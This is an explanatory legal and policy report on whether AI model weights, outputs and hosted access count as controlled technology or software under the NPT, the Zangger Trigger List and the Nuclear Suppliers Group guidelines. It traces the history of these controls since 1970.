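# Whether AI models count as controlled technology or software under nuclear export rules

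## Nuclear export controls and the parts of an AI model

Nuclear export controls are government rules on which nuclear goods and know-how may leave a country, and on what conditions. They cover uranium and plutonium, reactors and enrichment plants, certain industrial machines that a weapons programme could also use, and the related technical information. Two groups of supplier governments, the Zangger Committee and the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), maintain the lists that many national rules follow. The groups drew up these lists when technical information travelled through blueprints, manuals and visiting engineers. Large language models, which are AI systems trained on very large amounts of text, can now answer questions on the same subjects. Whether such a model counts as controlled technology or software, and whether it matters that its developer has published it, depends on how a treaty,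 the two groups' lists and several dozen national laws interact.

### The treaty article

Nuclear export controls have their legal basis in the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. Under Article III.2, each party agrees not to provide nuclear material, or equipment and material "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing special fissionable material, to a non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless the nuclear material involved is under safeguards. Special fissionable material means plutonium-239, uranium-233 and enriched uranium. Safeguards are the accounting and inspections by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. So a country that wants to sell a reactor vessel to such a state must first make sure inspectors will have access to the fuel that passes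 through the reactor.

Article III.2 of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty covers material and equipment, but not information. The safeguards it requires apply only to nuclear material, which inspectors can weigh and count, so they cannot be applied to a computer file. Article I separately forbids nuclear-weapon states from helping others make nuclear weapons, but it has no associated list of controlled items. The export rules on nuclear information come from later agreements among supplier states.

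### The two supplier groups

The treaty does not define "especially designed or prepared". Between 1971 and 1974, fifteen states met in Vienna, chaired by the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, to agree on what the phrase covered and to set common export terms so that suppliers competed fairly. The Zangger Committee's working paper for the 2026 NPT review conference (Zangger Committee, 2026) describes the two resulting memoranda, one on nuclear material and one on equipment and other material. The items in them are called the Trigger List because exporting one "triggers" a requirement for safeguards.

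The Zangger Committee now has 39 members. Its current list, in the IAEA's *Communication dated 13 November 2025 received from the Permanent Mission of Denmark* (2025), covers reactors, reprocessing, fuel fabrication, enrichment, heavy water and conversion, and the latest amendments dealt mainly with heavy water. In slides for the same review conference, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) explains that the Zangger list covers transfers of material and equipment, while the NSG's lists also cover technology. An AI model is neither material nor equipment, so the Zangger list is unlikely to apply to it and the NSG's lists are more relevant.

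The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) began in 1975, when seven supplier governments met in London after India's first nuclear test. India had extracted the plutonium for its device from a Canadian-supplied reactor that used American heavy water, according to Reitmann's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, a brief for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. The founders also wanted to commit suppliers outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including France, to common export rules. The NSG now has 48 participating governments and two sets of guidelines.

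Part 1 governs items made for nuclear use and their associated technology and software. "Technology" means specific information required to develop, produce or use a listed item. Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023), a supplier should send a Trigger List item or its technology to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if that state has accepted IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities. The receiving government must also give formal assurances that exclude any nuclear explosive use, and any later recipient must give the same assurances.

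Part 2 covers items that have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses, such as certain valves, pumps and lasers. Governments added it in 1992, after Iraq had diverted such imports to a secret weapons programme. Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023), the exporting government should judge the risk rather than apply a blanket safeguards condition. It should consider whether the item suits the stated use, whether the buyer has bought goods illegally before, and whether the goods could end up in a weapons programme or with terrorists. The buyer has to state where and how it will use the item and promise not to use it in a nuclear explosive activity.

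The two lists also differ in scope and wording. According to the NSG's account of itself, circulated in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), the Trigger List is illustrative, and its only test is whether an item is especially designed or prepared for processing, using or producing special fissionable material. The Dual-Use List is definitive and narrowly worded, and it covers weaponisation as well as the fuel cycle. Information in a model about enrichment plants is therefore relevant to both lists, while information about turning material into a weapon is relevant mainly to the Dual-Use List.

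Which list applies would make a large practical difference. For Trigger List exports, the British authorities must first obtain assurances from the recipient country's government. According to the UK government's *Export of nuclear equipment, material and technology*, some assurances arrive within weeks, but a fraction of cases take more than a year. A developer who posts a model on a public website makes it available in nearly every country at once, and no government could collect assurances from all of them. If an open-weight model were Trigger List technology, the licensing requirement would therefore amount to a ban on publishing it.

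### Who decides

None of these guidelines is law by itself. The NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026) reprints the Zangger Committee's own history, according to which its understandings "have no status in international law". Governments in the NSG make only a political commitment to apply its guidelines through national legislation. Each government issues or refuses its own export licences without a collective NSG decision, and as Reitmann points out, the NSG does not check whether its members apply the guidelines accurately.

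So no office in Vienna could rule on an AI model, and an exporter would have to ask a national authority, possibly more than one. In the United States, according to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, the Department of Energy regulates transfers of unclassified nuclear technology and assistance, the Commission regulates nuclear equipment and material, and the Department of Commerce handles dual-use items. A model that holds reactor know-how would presumably fall under the Department of Energy, and one that holds know-how about a dual-use machine tool would presumably fall under Commerce. A general-purpose model might hold some of both.

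National laws can also differ even when every country follows the guidelines. Both parts of the guidelines call for control of technology only "to the extent permitted by national legislation", so a country whose constitution protects publication can control less. Governments also update their laws at different times, because the NSG publishes agreed changes every year and sends consolidated texts to the IAEA every three years, and each government chooses which to act on. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) records that the European Union's list update of November 2025 incorporated the NSG's dual-use text of July 2024. By then the NSG had already agreed its changes for 2025.

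Those changes are roughly typical in scale. According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the 2025 plenary amended one dual-use entry, on turboexpanders, which are machines that cool gas. The IAEA published the consolidated lists on 21 April 2026. Any change needs the consent of every participating government, so adding an entry for AI models would require the United States, Russia and China to agree, which would be difficult at present. Reitmann reports that members share less information as geopolitical tensions rise, and they have failed since 2008 to agree on whether India may join.

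A government that wants to act sooner can do so alone, because the Part 2 guidelines let each supplier control items that are not on the list. The guidelines also contain a catch-all control, adopted in 2004, under which national law should require a licence for an unlisted item that is or may be intended for use in connection with a nuclear explosive activity. Listing an item does not ban its sale. In the IAEA circular, the NSG describes cooperation as the rule and restriction as the exception, and says that almost all refusals have concerned states with unsafeguarded nuclear programmes.

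### What crosses the border when someone shares a model

"Sharing an AI model" can mean four different things, and an export rule may treat each of them differently.

A language model is a very large calculation, and the weights are the numbers in it. During training, a computer adjusts billions of them until the calculation predicts text well. The finished weights are stored in a file. At two bytes each, 70 billion weights take up about 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Whatever the model absorbed from a reactor textbook is spread across the numbers and mixed with everything else it learned, so nobody can open the file and look up a fact as they would in a manual. The information comes out only when someone runs the model.

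To run a model, a program loads the weights, converts the user's question into numbers, performs the calculation and picks the next fragment of a word, repeating until the answer is complete. This program is fairly short and isn't specific to any subject. The same program can run a model trained on nuclear chemistry and one trained only on recipes, if the two share a design. Free versions are easy to find. Rules that treat technology and software separately fit models awkwardly, because the nuclear knowledge is in the weights, which are a table of numbers, and not in the program, which is the part most like ordinary software.

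A model's answers are ordinary text, tables, drawings or computer code, and a reader abroad can use them much as they would use an email from an engineer. The quality of the answers varies from model to model.

The last of the four is access to the running model. A user in another country sends questions through a website or programming interface and receives answers, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The user can ask follow-up questions, correct misunderstandings and supply documents for as long as the account is open. Export lawyers use the term "intangible transfer" when technology or software passes to someone without a physical shipment. The NSG Guidelines count instruction and consulting as forms of technology, so the continuing exchange might matter as well as each separate answer.

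Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and others use the model through a website or programming interface. The two differ mainly in how much control the developer has after release. The developer of a closed model can turn away customers from a given country, filter answers, keep logs and shut accounts. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can do none of this, and a downloader can train the model further, including to stop it from refusing dangerous requests.

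The label "closed" describes who can obtain a copy of a model's weights, not where the copies are stored. A company that serves its customers from a data centre abroad has sent the weights across a border, even though no customer can download them. "Open-weight" models can also come with conditions, as some developers attach licences that forbid certain uses or limit redistribution. These conditions could matter a good deal, since the NSG exempts information as "in the public domain" only if it is available without restrictions on further dissemination.

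### Four example models

The facts that matter for export control vary widely between AI models, so arguments about AI models in general tend to be mistaken. Four examples cover most of the range.

| Model | Training material | Who holds the weights | What a user abroad receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: general open-weight model | General text on all subjects | Anyone who downloads them | The weights, usually with code to run them |
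| B: general closed model | General text on all subjects | The developer | Access over the internet, and answers |
| C: closed model with plant data | General text, then a company's unpublished nuclear plant data | The developer | Access, if the developer grants it, and answers |
| D: model of published nuclear documents | Published nuclear documents only | Either the developer or the public | Depends on the release |

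Models A and B could be identical except for how their developers released them, so any difference in how the rules apply to them comes from publication. Model C is the clearest candidate for control because it contains plant data that was never public, and an engineer might well have needed a licence to send that data abroad before any model existed. Model D's training material was all already public, so a case for controlling it has to rest on what the training added, for instance by combining scattered documents into something more useful than a collection of them.

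A listed control applies to any part of these models only if that part is technology or software for a listed item, someone has transferred it, and no exemption applies. The exemptions include information in the public domain and basic scientific research. The result can differ for the parts of a single model. The weights of B might hold controlled information but never leave the building, while its answers leave constantly and mostly contain nothing that any list covers. The catch-all control instead applies to unlisted items and depends on what the recipient intends to do with them.

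## The history of technology controls in the two groups

When a rule's wording is ambiguous, one way to interpret it is to ask what its drafters wanted to control. The supplier governments sent each version of their nuclear export rules to the IAEA for publication, so anyone can compare the texts. But the NSG keeps its meetings confidential, and its members often gave no reason for a change. In those cases, the best clue is usually what the previous version had left uncontrolled.

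### The Zangger list

According to the working paper in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, the Zangger Committee agreed on its two memoranda in 1972. This was two years before India's nuclear test, so the committee's list was a response to the treaty's undefined wording, not to the test. In separate negotiations in February and March 1973, Soviet officials gave the Americans their own list of items that should require safeguards and proposed additions to the committee's list, according to *Pages 4-9 from FCO 551200* (2023), an archive summary of British Foreign Office papers.

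The memoranda that members sent to the IAEA in August 1974, published in *Communication Received from Members Regarding the Export of Nuclear Material* (1974), list physical goods and do not control drawings, data or training. The first covers uranium, thorium and plutonium. The second covers reactors and their main parts, heavy water, graphite, and plants or equipment for reprocessing, fuel fabrication and isotope separation. Many of the thresholds are in kilograms, and the drafters had in mind cargo that customs officers could inspect.

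The committee's list has grown from a few pages to more than forty. VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material*, a guide by a London verification research group, attributes the first revision, in 1990, to developments in nuclear technology. The committee added heavy water plants in 1978, more detail on centrifuges in 1984, several enrichment processes in 1994 and uranium conversion in 2000. The consolidated version that the IAEA published on 21 November 2025 still has no entry for technology or software.

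The wording of two similar notes suggests that the Zangger Committee left information out on purpose. Both groups have a note warning that plants for separating non-radioactive isotopes, which have medical and industrial uses, closely resemble uranium enrichment plants. The NSG's version, in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Brazil* (2007), refers to "plants, equipment and technology" and tells governments to review how they classify information. The Zangger Committee adopted a nearly identical note in February 2008, but left out technology and the words about classifying information. This matches the scope of the treaty article the committee was working from, which covers only material and equipment.

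An AI model therefore falls outside the Zangger list, whatever information it contains and however its developer releases it. The only exception would be a model exported inside listed hardware. The list's description of a reactor includes the equipment that controls the power level in the core, so a model built into that equipment would be part of a controlled export, though the equipment would be controlled even without the model.

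Each member government reserves the right to control relevant items beyond the list, and the United States told the IAEA in 1974 that it already required safeguards on more equipment and material than the list included. A government could therefore license AI models without violating the committee's rules, but it could not say that those rules required it to.

The two groups have tried to keep their equipment entries in step. At a Vienna meeting, apparently in the early 1990s, members reviewed a revised NSG Trigger List to align it with the Zangger list. The American delegation suggested that the Zangger list might eventually become a subset of the NSG's, according to another archive summary, *Pages 79-80 from FCO 177-96* (2023). That is roughly what has happened in substance, since the equipment entries are now very similar and only the NSG's lists control information.

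### The 1978 guidelines

India's test exposed a weakness in controls that cover only equipment. A country can import one plant under safeguards, learn how it works, and build a second from local parts without importing any listed items. The NSG's first guidelines tried to close this gap for enrichment, reprocessing and heavy water plants, the three kinds that worried suppliers most.

Fifteen governments sent their nuclear export guidelines to the IAEA in January 1978. The published text, *Communication Received from Certain Member States* (1978), defines "technology" as "technical data in physical form" that the supplying country has designated as important to designing, building, running or maintaining an enrichment, reprocessing or heavy water plant or its critical parts. The definition excluded data available to the public, such as in books and periodicals. It also did not cover know-how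 for reactors and fuel fabrication, or anything explained aloud. For transfers outside the rule, the guidelines asked suppliers only to exercise "prudence".

The drafters applied safeguards to plants rather than trying to track the knowledge after it was transferred. A country that received such technology had to accept safeguards on every plant of the same type that it built during an agreed period, which had to last at least twenty years from the start-up of the first plant. During that period, suppliers would conclusively presume that any new plant of that type used the transferred technology, so the recipient could not argue that its own engineers had developed the technology independently.

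This was a sensible approach because inspectors can visit a plant but cannot inspect what its builders know. It requires an identifiable supplier, a recipient government that has signed an undertaking, and a date of transfer. A licensed sale of a model trained on plant data (model C) could meet those conditions, but the release of an open-weight model (model A) could not, because it involves no such undertaking.

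Belgium, Japan and Switzerland each told the IAEA that they did not yet have the laws needed to apply even these narrow technology provisions in full. Their existing laws evidently gave them more power over goods than over documents.

The drafters of the 1978 text had in mind data carried in drawings, specifications and manuals. Under that text, a drive holding a model's weights might have counted as data in physical form, but only if the exporting government had designated the data as important. A model's answers read on a screen abroad probably would not have counted.

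### The Dual-Use List of 1992

The NSG was inactive from 1978 to 1991. According to the history of the group that the IAEA circulated in May 2026, two events revived it. First, a committee at the 1990 NPT review conference recommended that suppliers coordinate controls on items, such as tritium, that the treaty does not mention but that matter for weapons. The second event was the later discovery of Iraq's secret programme, which had used unlisted industrial goods to make Trigger List equipment.

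The loophole resembled the one from the 1970s, but was one step earlier in the supply chain. India had used a reactor it received for another purpose, while Iraq had been buying the means to make equipment that no supplier would sell it. Making equipment requires instructions as well as machines, and the NSG's 1992 decision covered dual-use "equipment, material, and technology" from the start. In 2004, the group extended its controls further with a catch-all for unlisted items.

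### Know-how for every listed item

Meanwhile, the 1978 rule on Trigger List technology stayed in place. The first revision of the guidelines still contained the old paragraph on safeguards for copied plants, as shown in a copy kept by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). In October 1995 the governments extended the controls to technology "directly associated with" any item on the list and wrote the definition on which the current one is based. The IAEA's *Nuclear Transfers* (1995) contains the new text.

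| | 1978 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Plants and equipment | Enrichment, reprocessing and heavy water | Everything on the Trigger List |
| What counts as technology | Data that the supplying country designates as important | Specific information required to develop, produce or use an item |
| Documents and records | Technical data in physical form | Blueprints, formulae, manuals and the like, including on disk, tape or read-only memory |
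| People | Not covered | Instruction, skills, training, working knowledge, consulting |
| Published information | Exempt | Exempt |
| Basic scientific research | No exemption | Exempt |

The governments cited no incident in the note that accompanied the change. The most likely reason for the change is that the two halves of the guidelines no longer matched. After 1992, a supplier following both was supposed to control know-how for a dual-use machine but not the design of a reactor vessel. The governments also said in the note that buyers should not be able to defeat the controls by importing components, so they were clearly thinking about how buyers might get around the list.

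This amendment matters most for AI models. It removed the need for a government to designate the data in advance, so information now counts because of what it enables someone to do. It extended the controls to teaching and advice, which leave nothing for customs to inspect. It also added electronic storage media as examples, after the words "such as", so other media can qualify too. The word "models" appears among the examples, between diagrams and formulae, but in 1995 it must have meant engineering or mathematical models, not AI models.

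The new research exemption was probably added because the controls had widened. A rule limited to designated data about three kinds of plant posed little danger to universities, but one covering working knowledge about every listed item could have applied to a university seminar. The exemption for published information, by contrast, is as old as the control on technology itself, so the NSG guidelines have never treated freely published nuclear information as controlled technology.

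Computer networks do not appear in the 1995 definition, although engineers were already using email. The 2007 text gives the same three examples of media: disk, tape and read-only memory. The NSG has dealt with networks mainly through guidance, and in 2025 it finished reviewing its good-practice paper on intangible transfers.

### Withholding know-how about enrichment

Two later amendments to Part 1 concerned who should receive sensitive knowledge and did not change its definition. The Nuclear Suppliers Group addressed nuclear terrorism in a May 2003 revision. By 2007 the section on technology also included a request that suppliers promote the protection of information on the design, construction and operation of listed facilities, to guard against terrorist attacks on those facilities.

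The second amendment, of July 2011, tightened the rules for enrichment and reprocessing, where the guidelines had until then asked suppliers for "restraint". The new text, in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Netherlands* (2011), set minimum conditions. A recipient must, among other things, be a party to the NPT in full compliance with it, have effective export controls, and have an agreement with the supplier that rules out explosive use. For enrichment methods already proven on a significant scale by the end of 2008, suppliers should also avoid, as far as practicable, transferring "enabling design and manufacturing technology", and should sell equipment only on terms that do not let the buyer copy it.

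The letter announcing the change does not mention a particular case that prompted it. The original 1978 guidelines accepted that a buyer might reproduce a plant and required safeguards on the copy. Under the 2011 rules, the supplier instead tries to keep the buyer from learning how to build a copy. Partners in a joint enrichment company may still share this knowledge, and a supplier may still give a customer the information it needs for regulation and for safe installation and operation, as long as this does not reveal the enabling technology.

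A supplier can separate operating information from enabling information in documents by handing over the operating manual and keeping the manufacturing drawings. This would be much harder with a model trained on both. If an enrichment company used its internal files to build a maintenance assistant for foreign customers, it could instruct the model to refuse questions about manufacturing, but the knowledge would still be in the weights. To stay safely within the 2011 rule, the company would have to leave the manufacturing files out of the training data.

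### Software

Controls on software came later than those on technology, and their origin is harder to trace. In October 1995 the title of the Part 2 guidelines mentioned equipment, material and related technology. The title of the March 2000 version, quoted in a South African government notice that adopted the dual-use list as national law, also included software. The change shows that software had become a category of its own by 2000, though earlier entries may have mentioned computer programs.

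Part 1 added software controls later. The 2007 version has a "Technology Controls" section but no equivalent for software. The 2023 version covers both, so software was added between those dates, most likely during the 2010 to 2013 list review. The NSG's published history does not include the date of the change or the reason for it.

A plausible reason is that the old definition fitted programs badly. "Technical data" describes something that people read, such as a manual or a drawing, even when it is stored on a disk. But a buyer can use a program that simulates a process or runs a machine without reading any of its code, so governments that wanted to control such programs had reason to name them separately. If so, their decision is relevant to AI models, which people can also use without reading the file. It suggests that at least some suppliers doubted whether "technology" was broad enough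 to cover everything stored in digital form. The NSG's 2026 history suggests otherwise, since it describes the Trigger List as covering "technology (including software)", as though software were part of technology.

### The review of 2010 to 2013

Most changes to the lists have concerned single entries. In 2010, however, the NSG's annual plenary in Christchurch decided on a "fundamental review" of both lists to keep up with technological developments. No test or smuggling case prompted the review. Technical experts from the participating governments met regularly for three years, and the 2013 plenary in Prague completed the review with 54 agreed amendments. The Zangger Committee issued its own updated list in June 2014.

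The Prague plenary also set up a permanent body, the Technical Experts Group, to keep the lists complete and up to date. It takes up questions referred by the NSG's Consultative Group, which handles matters relating to the guidelines between plenaries. These questions may include whether the lists properly account for "new and emerging technologies" that apply to nuclear activities. The experts can only make recommendations.

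A proposal on AI models would presumably go through this group, whose mandate is broad enough to cover one. However, the NSG's history, updated in May 2026, does not mention AI. None of the review's 54 amendments covers AI either, but the review ended in 2013, years before language models could answer technical questions usefully, so the omission is not evidence of what governments think of such models today.

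### How far the history helps

Nobody who drafted these rules was thinking of language models. Their intentions can still help in interpreting the rules, and the record contains evidence for both sides of the argument over whether AI models are covered.

Those who think the lists can cover a model would point to how the NSG's controls have broadened. The NSG began with paper records about three kinds of plant and later added dual-use goods, electronic storage, teaching and advice, and software. Since 1995, the test for technology has been whether the information is required for a listed item, and the media are named only as examples. A government that treated model weights as another way of storing technical data would be continuing this long trend.

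The opposing argument is that the governments made those changes by amending the text when something important fell outside it. They waited until 1995 to cover an engineer's advice, and then wrote a new definition rather than stretching "technical data in physical form" to include it. They also gave software its own category. On this view, if weights differ from every earlier carrier, the governments should amend the text again, and a model is outside the list until they do.

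Which argument is stronger depends on how much the model differs from earlier carriers. A model that reproduces passages from a confidential plant manual is used much like a disk with the manual on it, and the history strongly supports treating the two alike. The case is weaker for a general model that was not trained on such a manual and combines public facts into an answer that no document contains. Every earlier carrier held information that someone had written down or knew, so the drafters had no occasion to consider information that first appears when a customer asks for it.

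The history also carries limited legal weight. A licensing officer or judge would apply a national law, and the legislature that passed it may have had its own aims. The history is more useful as a guide to what governments will do next. The guidelines of 1978 and 1992 both followed the discovery that a country had already exploited a gap. The review of 2010 to 2013 is the main example of the group looking for gaps before anyone was known to have used them, and it took three years.

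## Whether weights and answers meet the definition of technology

The history does not settle the matter, so a licensing officer would start from the wording. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's July 2023 guidelines use the same definition of technology for both the Part 1 and Part 2 lists. They define it as "specific information required" to develop, produce or use a listed item, which may consist of technical data or technical assistance. The group updated the Part 2 list in July 2025 but changed only an equipment entry, so the definition should still stand.

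Information has to meet every element of this definition. A model's weights, a single answer and a long session of help can differ in whether they do, so a model whose weights fall outside the definition may still give answers that fall within it.

### Specific information

The guidelines do not define "specific". In ordinary English it can mean detailed or particular to one thing, and general education about nuclear physics is neither. The UK government's *Exporting military or dual-use technology* (2021), a guide for exporters, gives the example of a company that makes mass spectrometers, some of which need a licence, and sends marketing material about them to a trade fair abroad. The material describes the products and quotes satisfied customers, but it contains nothing specific that anyone would need to develop, produce or use them. It is therefore not technology, even though it is about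 controlled goods.

Most answers a general model gives about nuclear energy would not meet the definition of technology, for the same reason. An explanation of how a reactor produces electricity is about a listed item but would not help anyone build one. An answer that gave the working procedure for a particular listed component could meet the definition, even though a machine wrote it.

The answer would also have to be mostly correct. A fluent procedure with invented values is not information required to make the item. One wrong figure in an otherwise sound procedure would not take it outside the definition, just as a blueprint with a misprint is still a blueprint. A licensing officer might need an expert to tell the two cases apart, and the developer of a model that gives millions of answers a day could not have an expert check each one.

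A long session is harder to judge, because twenty answers might each contain only textbook material but together solve a fault in one reactor's coolant pump. The definition does not specify a unit of information, so an authority could assess the session as a whole, as it would a consulting contract. That seems the better approach, because otherwise a supplier could avoid control by sending a manual one page at a time. The guidelines already rule this out for hardware, where the controls "should not be defeated by the transfer of component parts".

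### The meaning of "required"

Neither part of the guidelines defines "required". The strictest meaning would be information without which nobody could make the item. This can't be right, because engineers can usually make an item in several ways, so no single blueprint would be required and the control would cover almost nothing. The loosest meaning, anything a builder needs to know, would include even arithmetic. The drafters presumably meant something in between, but they left each government to decide what.

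Other export lists define "required" technology explicitly and more narrowly. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of governments that coordinates export controls on conventional arms and many dual-use goods, limits the term to the portion of technology "peculiarly responsible for achieving or extending the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions". National lists, including the UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025), also use this definition.

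The British guide for exporters illustrates this with an electronic converter that needs a licence because it works over an extended temperature range. If the factory makes it by the same methods as an ordinary converter, those methods are not controlled. A method unique to the extended range needs a licence, even if someone later uses it for an uncontrolled product.

The British list applies this narrow meaning only to Categories 1 to 9, which contain most of the items on the NSG's Dual-Use List. Trigger List items are in Category 0 and have a separate Nuclear Technology Note, which controls all technology "directly associated with" them. According to the UK government, nuclear technology controls are therefore broader.

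| | NSG Guidelines | UK list, Category 0 | UK list, Categories 1 to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to the listed item | "Required" for it, with no definition, and "directly associated" with it | "Necessary" for it and "directly associated" with it | "Necessary" for it and "required" in the narrow sense |
| Know-how common to listed and ordinary products | Unclear | Controlled if directly associated with a listed item | Not controlled |
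| Form of the information | "May take" the form of technical data or assistance | "Takes" one of those forms | "Takes" one of those forms |

This difference matters a good deal for AI models because much of their engineering knowledge applies to both nuclear and ordinary industry. If a model applies general knowledge of corrosion to a customer's dual-use machine tool, its answer would probably not be controlled under the narrow meaning, because nothing in it is responsible for the machine's controlled precision. If the model applies the same knowledge to a reactor's primary coolant pump, an authority could say that the answer is directly associated with a Trigger List item.

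The narrow meaning is also hard to apply to weights. An exporter can remove the controlled portion from a manual, but nobody can reliably do this with the weights of a general model, because the numbers that help produce answers about a listed machine also help produce answers about unlisted ones. A government using the Wassenaar definition would struggle to say which portion of the file it was controlling.

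Neither meaning depends on whether the user could have found the information elsewhere. A fact found in every library may still be required to build a listed item. If such a fact is not controlled, it is because the public domain exemption applies.

### Development, production and use

The guidelines define these three words broadly. "Development" covers all phases before production, from design research and design concepts to prototypes, pilot production schemes and layouts. "Production" covers construction, production engineering, manufacture, integration, assembly, inspection, testing and quality assurance. "Use" means operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul or refurbishing. An engineer's question about a listed item nearly always concerns at least one of these activities. Early brainstorming can count too, because design concepts are part of development.

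The definition does not cover some kinds of help, such as advice on finding a willing seller or setting up a front company, because that advice concerns the purchase of an item, not its development, production or use. This is true whether a person or an AI model gives the advice. For a covert programme that depends on imports, as Iraq's did, such advice could be as useful as a technical answer.

An exporter's lawyer might exploit a small difference between the two parts of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines. Part 1 ends its definition of "use" with "overhaul or refurbishing", while Part 2 and the British list have "overhaul and refurbishing". Read literally, "and" means that information must cover every activity from operation to refurbishing before it counts as technology for use. A model that only taught people to operate a dual-use machine would then fall outside the definition,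 although one that only taught people to operate a reactor would still meet the definition in Part 1. The drafters may not have intended any difference, and a government worried about a particular model would be unlikely to accept the literal reading.

None of these definitions excludes weights. A model, like a technical library, can cover every phase of an item's life. It is harder to show that weights are "specific information" and that they are linked to a listed item.

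### Listed items and the gap for complete weapons

Information counts as technology only in relation to an item on the Trigger List, which covers materials, reactors and other plants, and the equipment made for them. The reactor entry excludes fusion reactors, so detailed help with designing a fusion reactor is not technology under that entry, while similar help with a fission reactor might be.

The Dual-Use List adds industrial equipment, materials and some software, so information needed to write a listed program can also be technology. Many people use language models to write code. Model output that explains how to write a listed control program for a machine tool might supply technology even if it doesn't include the finished program.

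Neither list has an entry for a complete nuclear weapon. According to the NSG's history in the IAEA circular, the Dual-Use List covers weaponisation through particular materials, machines and components. Knowledge of how a whole weapon fits together is technology only where it concerns one of those items. If a model answered one question about maintaining a listed machine tool and another about weapons in general, only the first answer would therefore meet the definition.

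The entries for nuclear material do not clearly close this gap. Plutonium and enriched uranium are on the Trigger List, and a weapon uses them, so information on weapons might look like technology for the "use" of a listed item. But the guidelines define "use" as operation, installation, maintenance and so on, which are terms for machines rather than material. "Production" fits material better, but it covers how a country obtains the material, not what the country does with it afterwards.

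The gap follows from the guidelines' purpose. Part 1 sets conditions for transfers "for peaceful purposes", and no government would license the sale of a nuclear weapon, so the drafters had no reason to list one. Part 2 does refer to weapons, in a rule that suppliers should not authorise listed items for a "nuclear explosive activity" in a non-nuclear-weapon state. Such activity includes researching, designing, manufacturing or testing a nuclear explosive device or its components. But this rule restricts the use of items already on the list and does not add weapon knowledge to it.

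Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty covers part of what the lists leave out. The treaty's five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) undertake not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone. They also undertake not "in any way to assist, encourage, or induce" a non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire them. This undertaking has no exemption for published information, and "in any way" is wide enough to include advice.

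Article I would clearly apply if a government laboratory trained a model on weapon designs and gave it to a state that wanted a weapon. Whether it applies to a private company's model is much less clear. The article binds governments, so someone would have to show that the government itself had assisted, for instance by supplying the training data or by approving the transfer knowing its purpose. A government's failure to stop a general open-weight release looks like a weak case, because "assist, encourage, or induce" most naturally means helping a recipient towards a known aim.

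Article I's duty not to assist is meant to prevent new nuclear-armed states, so it does not mention help to a terrorist group that is trying to build a weapon. Article I also does not bind the more than 180 non-nuclear-weapon states in the treaty, some of which have their own AI developers. Article II forbids those states to make nuclear weapons or to seek or receive help in making them, but it does not forbid them to give help. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, partly fills these gaps by forbidding all states to support non-state groups that try to obtain nuclear weapons and by requiring all states to maintain domestic controls, including export controls.

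National law probably matters more to a developer than any of these. Many countries keep weapon designs secret under separate laws. The United States, for example, treats nuclear weapon design data as restricted under its Atomic Energy Act, and the government has taken the position that this includes data private people work out for themselves. Export law can also depend on purpose instead of the list. The UK government describes its definition of technology as "very broad" where weapons of mass destruction are concerned. It requires a licence to provide technical assistance for such weapons to anyone abroad, and even to transfer technology within the country if the weapons work will take place outside it. The NSG's own catch-all control also depends on the recipient's purpose. These rules can cover an answer about a complete weapon because of secrecy or intended use, not because the answer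 is technology for a listed item.

### Weights as technical data

Under the guidelines, technical data can be blueprints, plans, diagrams, models, formulas, designs, specifications, manuals or instructions, on paper or in electronic storage. An answer on a screen easily fits this description, because it can be a diagram, a formula or a set of instructions, and the user can save it.

The word "model" does not establish that AI models are technical data, because it appears in a list of engineering documents and did not refer to AI in 1995. Even if a court read the word to include AI models, the list only gives examples of the forms that information can take. An AI model, like a manual, would still be technical data only if it contained specific information required for a listed item.

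The engineering meaning does cover one kind of AI model. Engineers sometimes train a neural network to predict how one component will behave, because the network runs faster than a full simulation. If the component is on a list, the network is a mathematical model of a listed item, and its weights could well be technical data. A language model is different because it does not represent any particular component.

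National lists give more examples of technology than the NSG's text. The UK government's list of December 2025 includes tables and algorithms, neither of which the NSG mentions. "Algorithms" is a recent addition. The definition in the 2021 British guide omits it, and the European Union added it in November 2025, according to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821*. Even if weights were described as a very large table, or a trained network as an algorithm, the information would still have to be necessary for listed goods. European exporters should also check for later changes, because AEB's *Check your material master*, a guide to the EU's control list, reports that a new version came into force on 20 November 2026 and updated certain technical definitions.

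The serious argument that weights are technical data is that they record what the model was trained on. Training on a manual changes the weights, and if the model can later reproduce what was in the manual, the weights must contain it in coded form. On this argument, weights can be technical data even though their format is unusual and people cannot read the file directly. The UK government requires a licence for controlled technology whether or not the sender encrypts it, and people cannot read an encrypted file either until a program decrypts it.

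Encryption is only a partial analogy for model weights. Decryption returns the same document every time, and the sender knows which document it is. A model words its answers differently from one question to the next, mixes sources together and may have kept only traces of any one of them. Even its developer cannot list everything in the weights. Tests show that models keep some training text word for word and lose much of the rest, so the degree to which weights are a recording can vary from one document to another.

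The opposing view is that weights are a general ability. A model uses the same weights to answer questions about cooking and about reactors, and nothing specific exists until somebody asks. The answer also depends partly on the user's question, since a well-informed engineer will get more out of the model than a beginner. On this view, weights are most like an education. Nobody needs a licence under these definitions for a general course in mechanical engineering, although a graduate who later advises a foreign enrichment plant may well need one.

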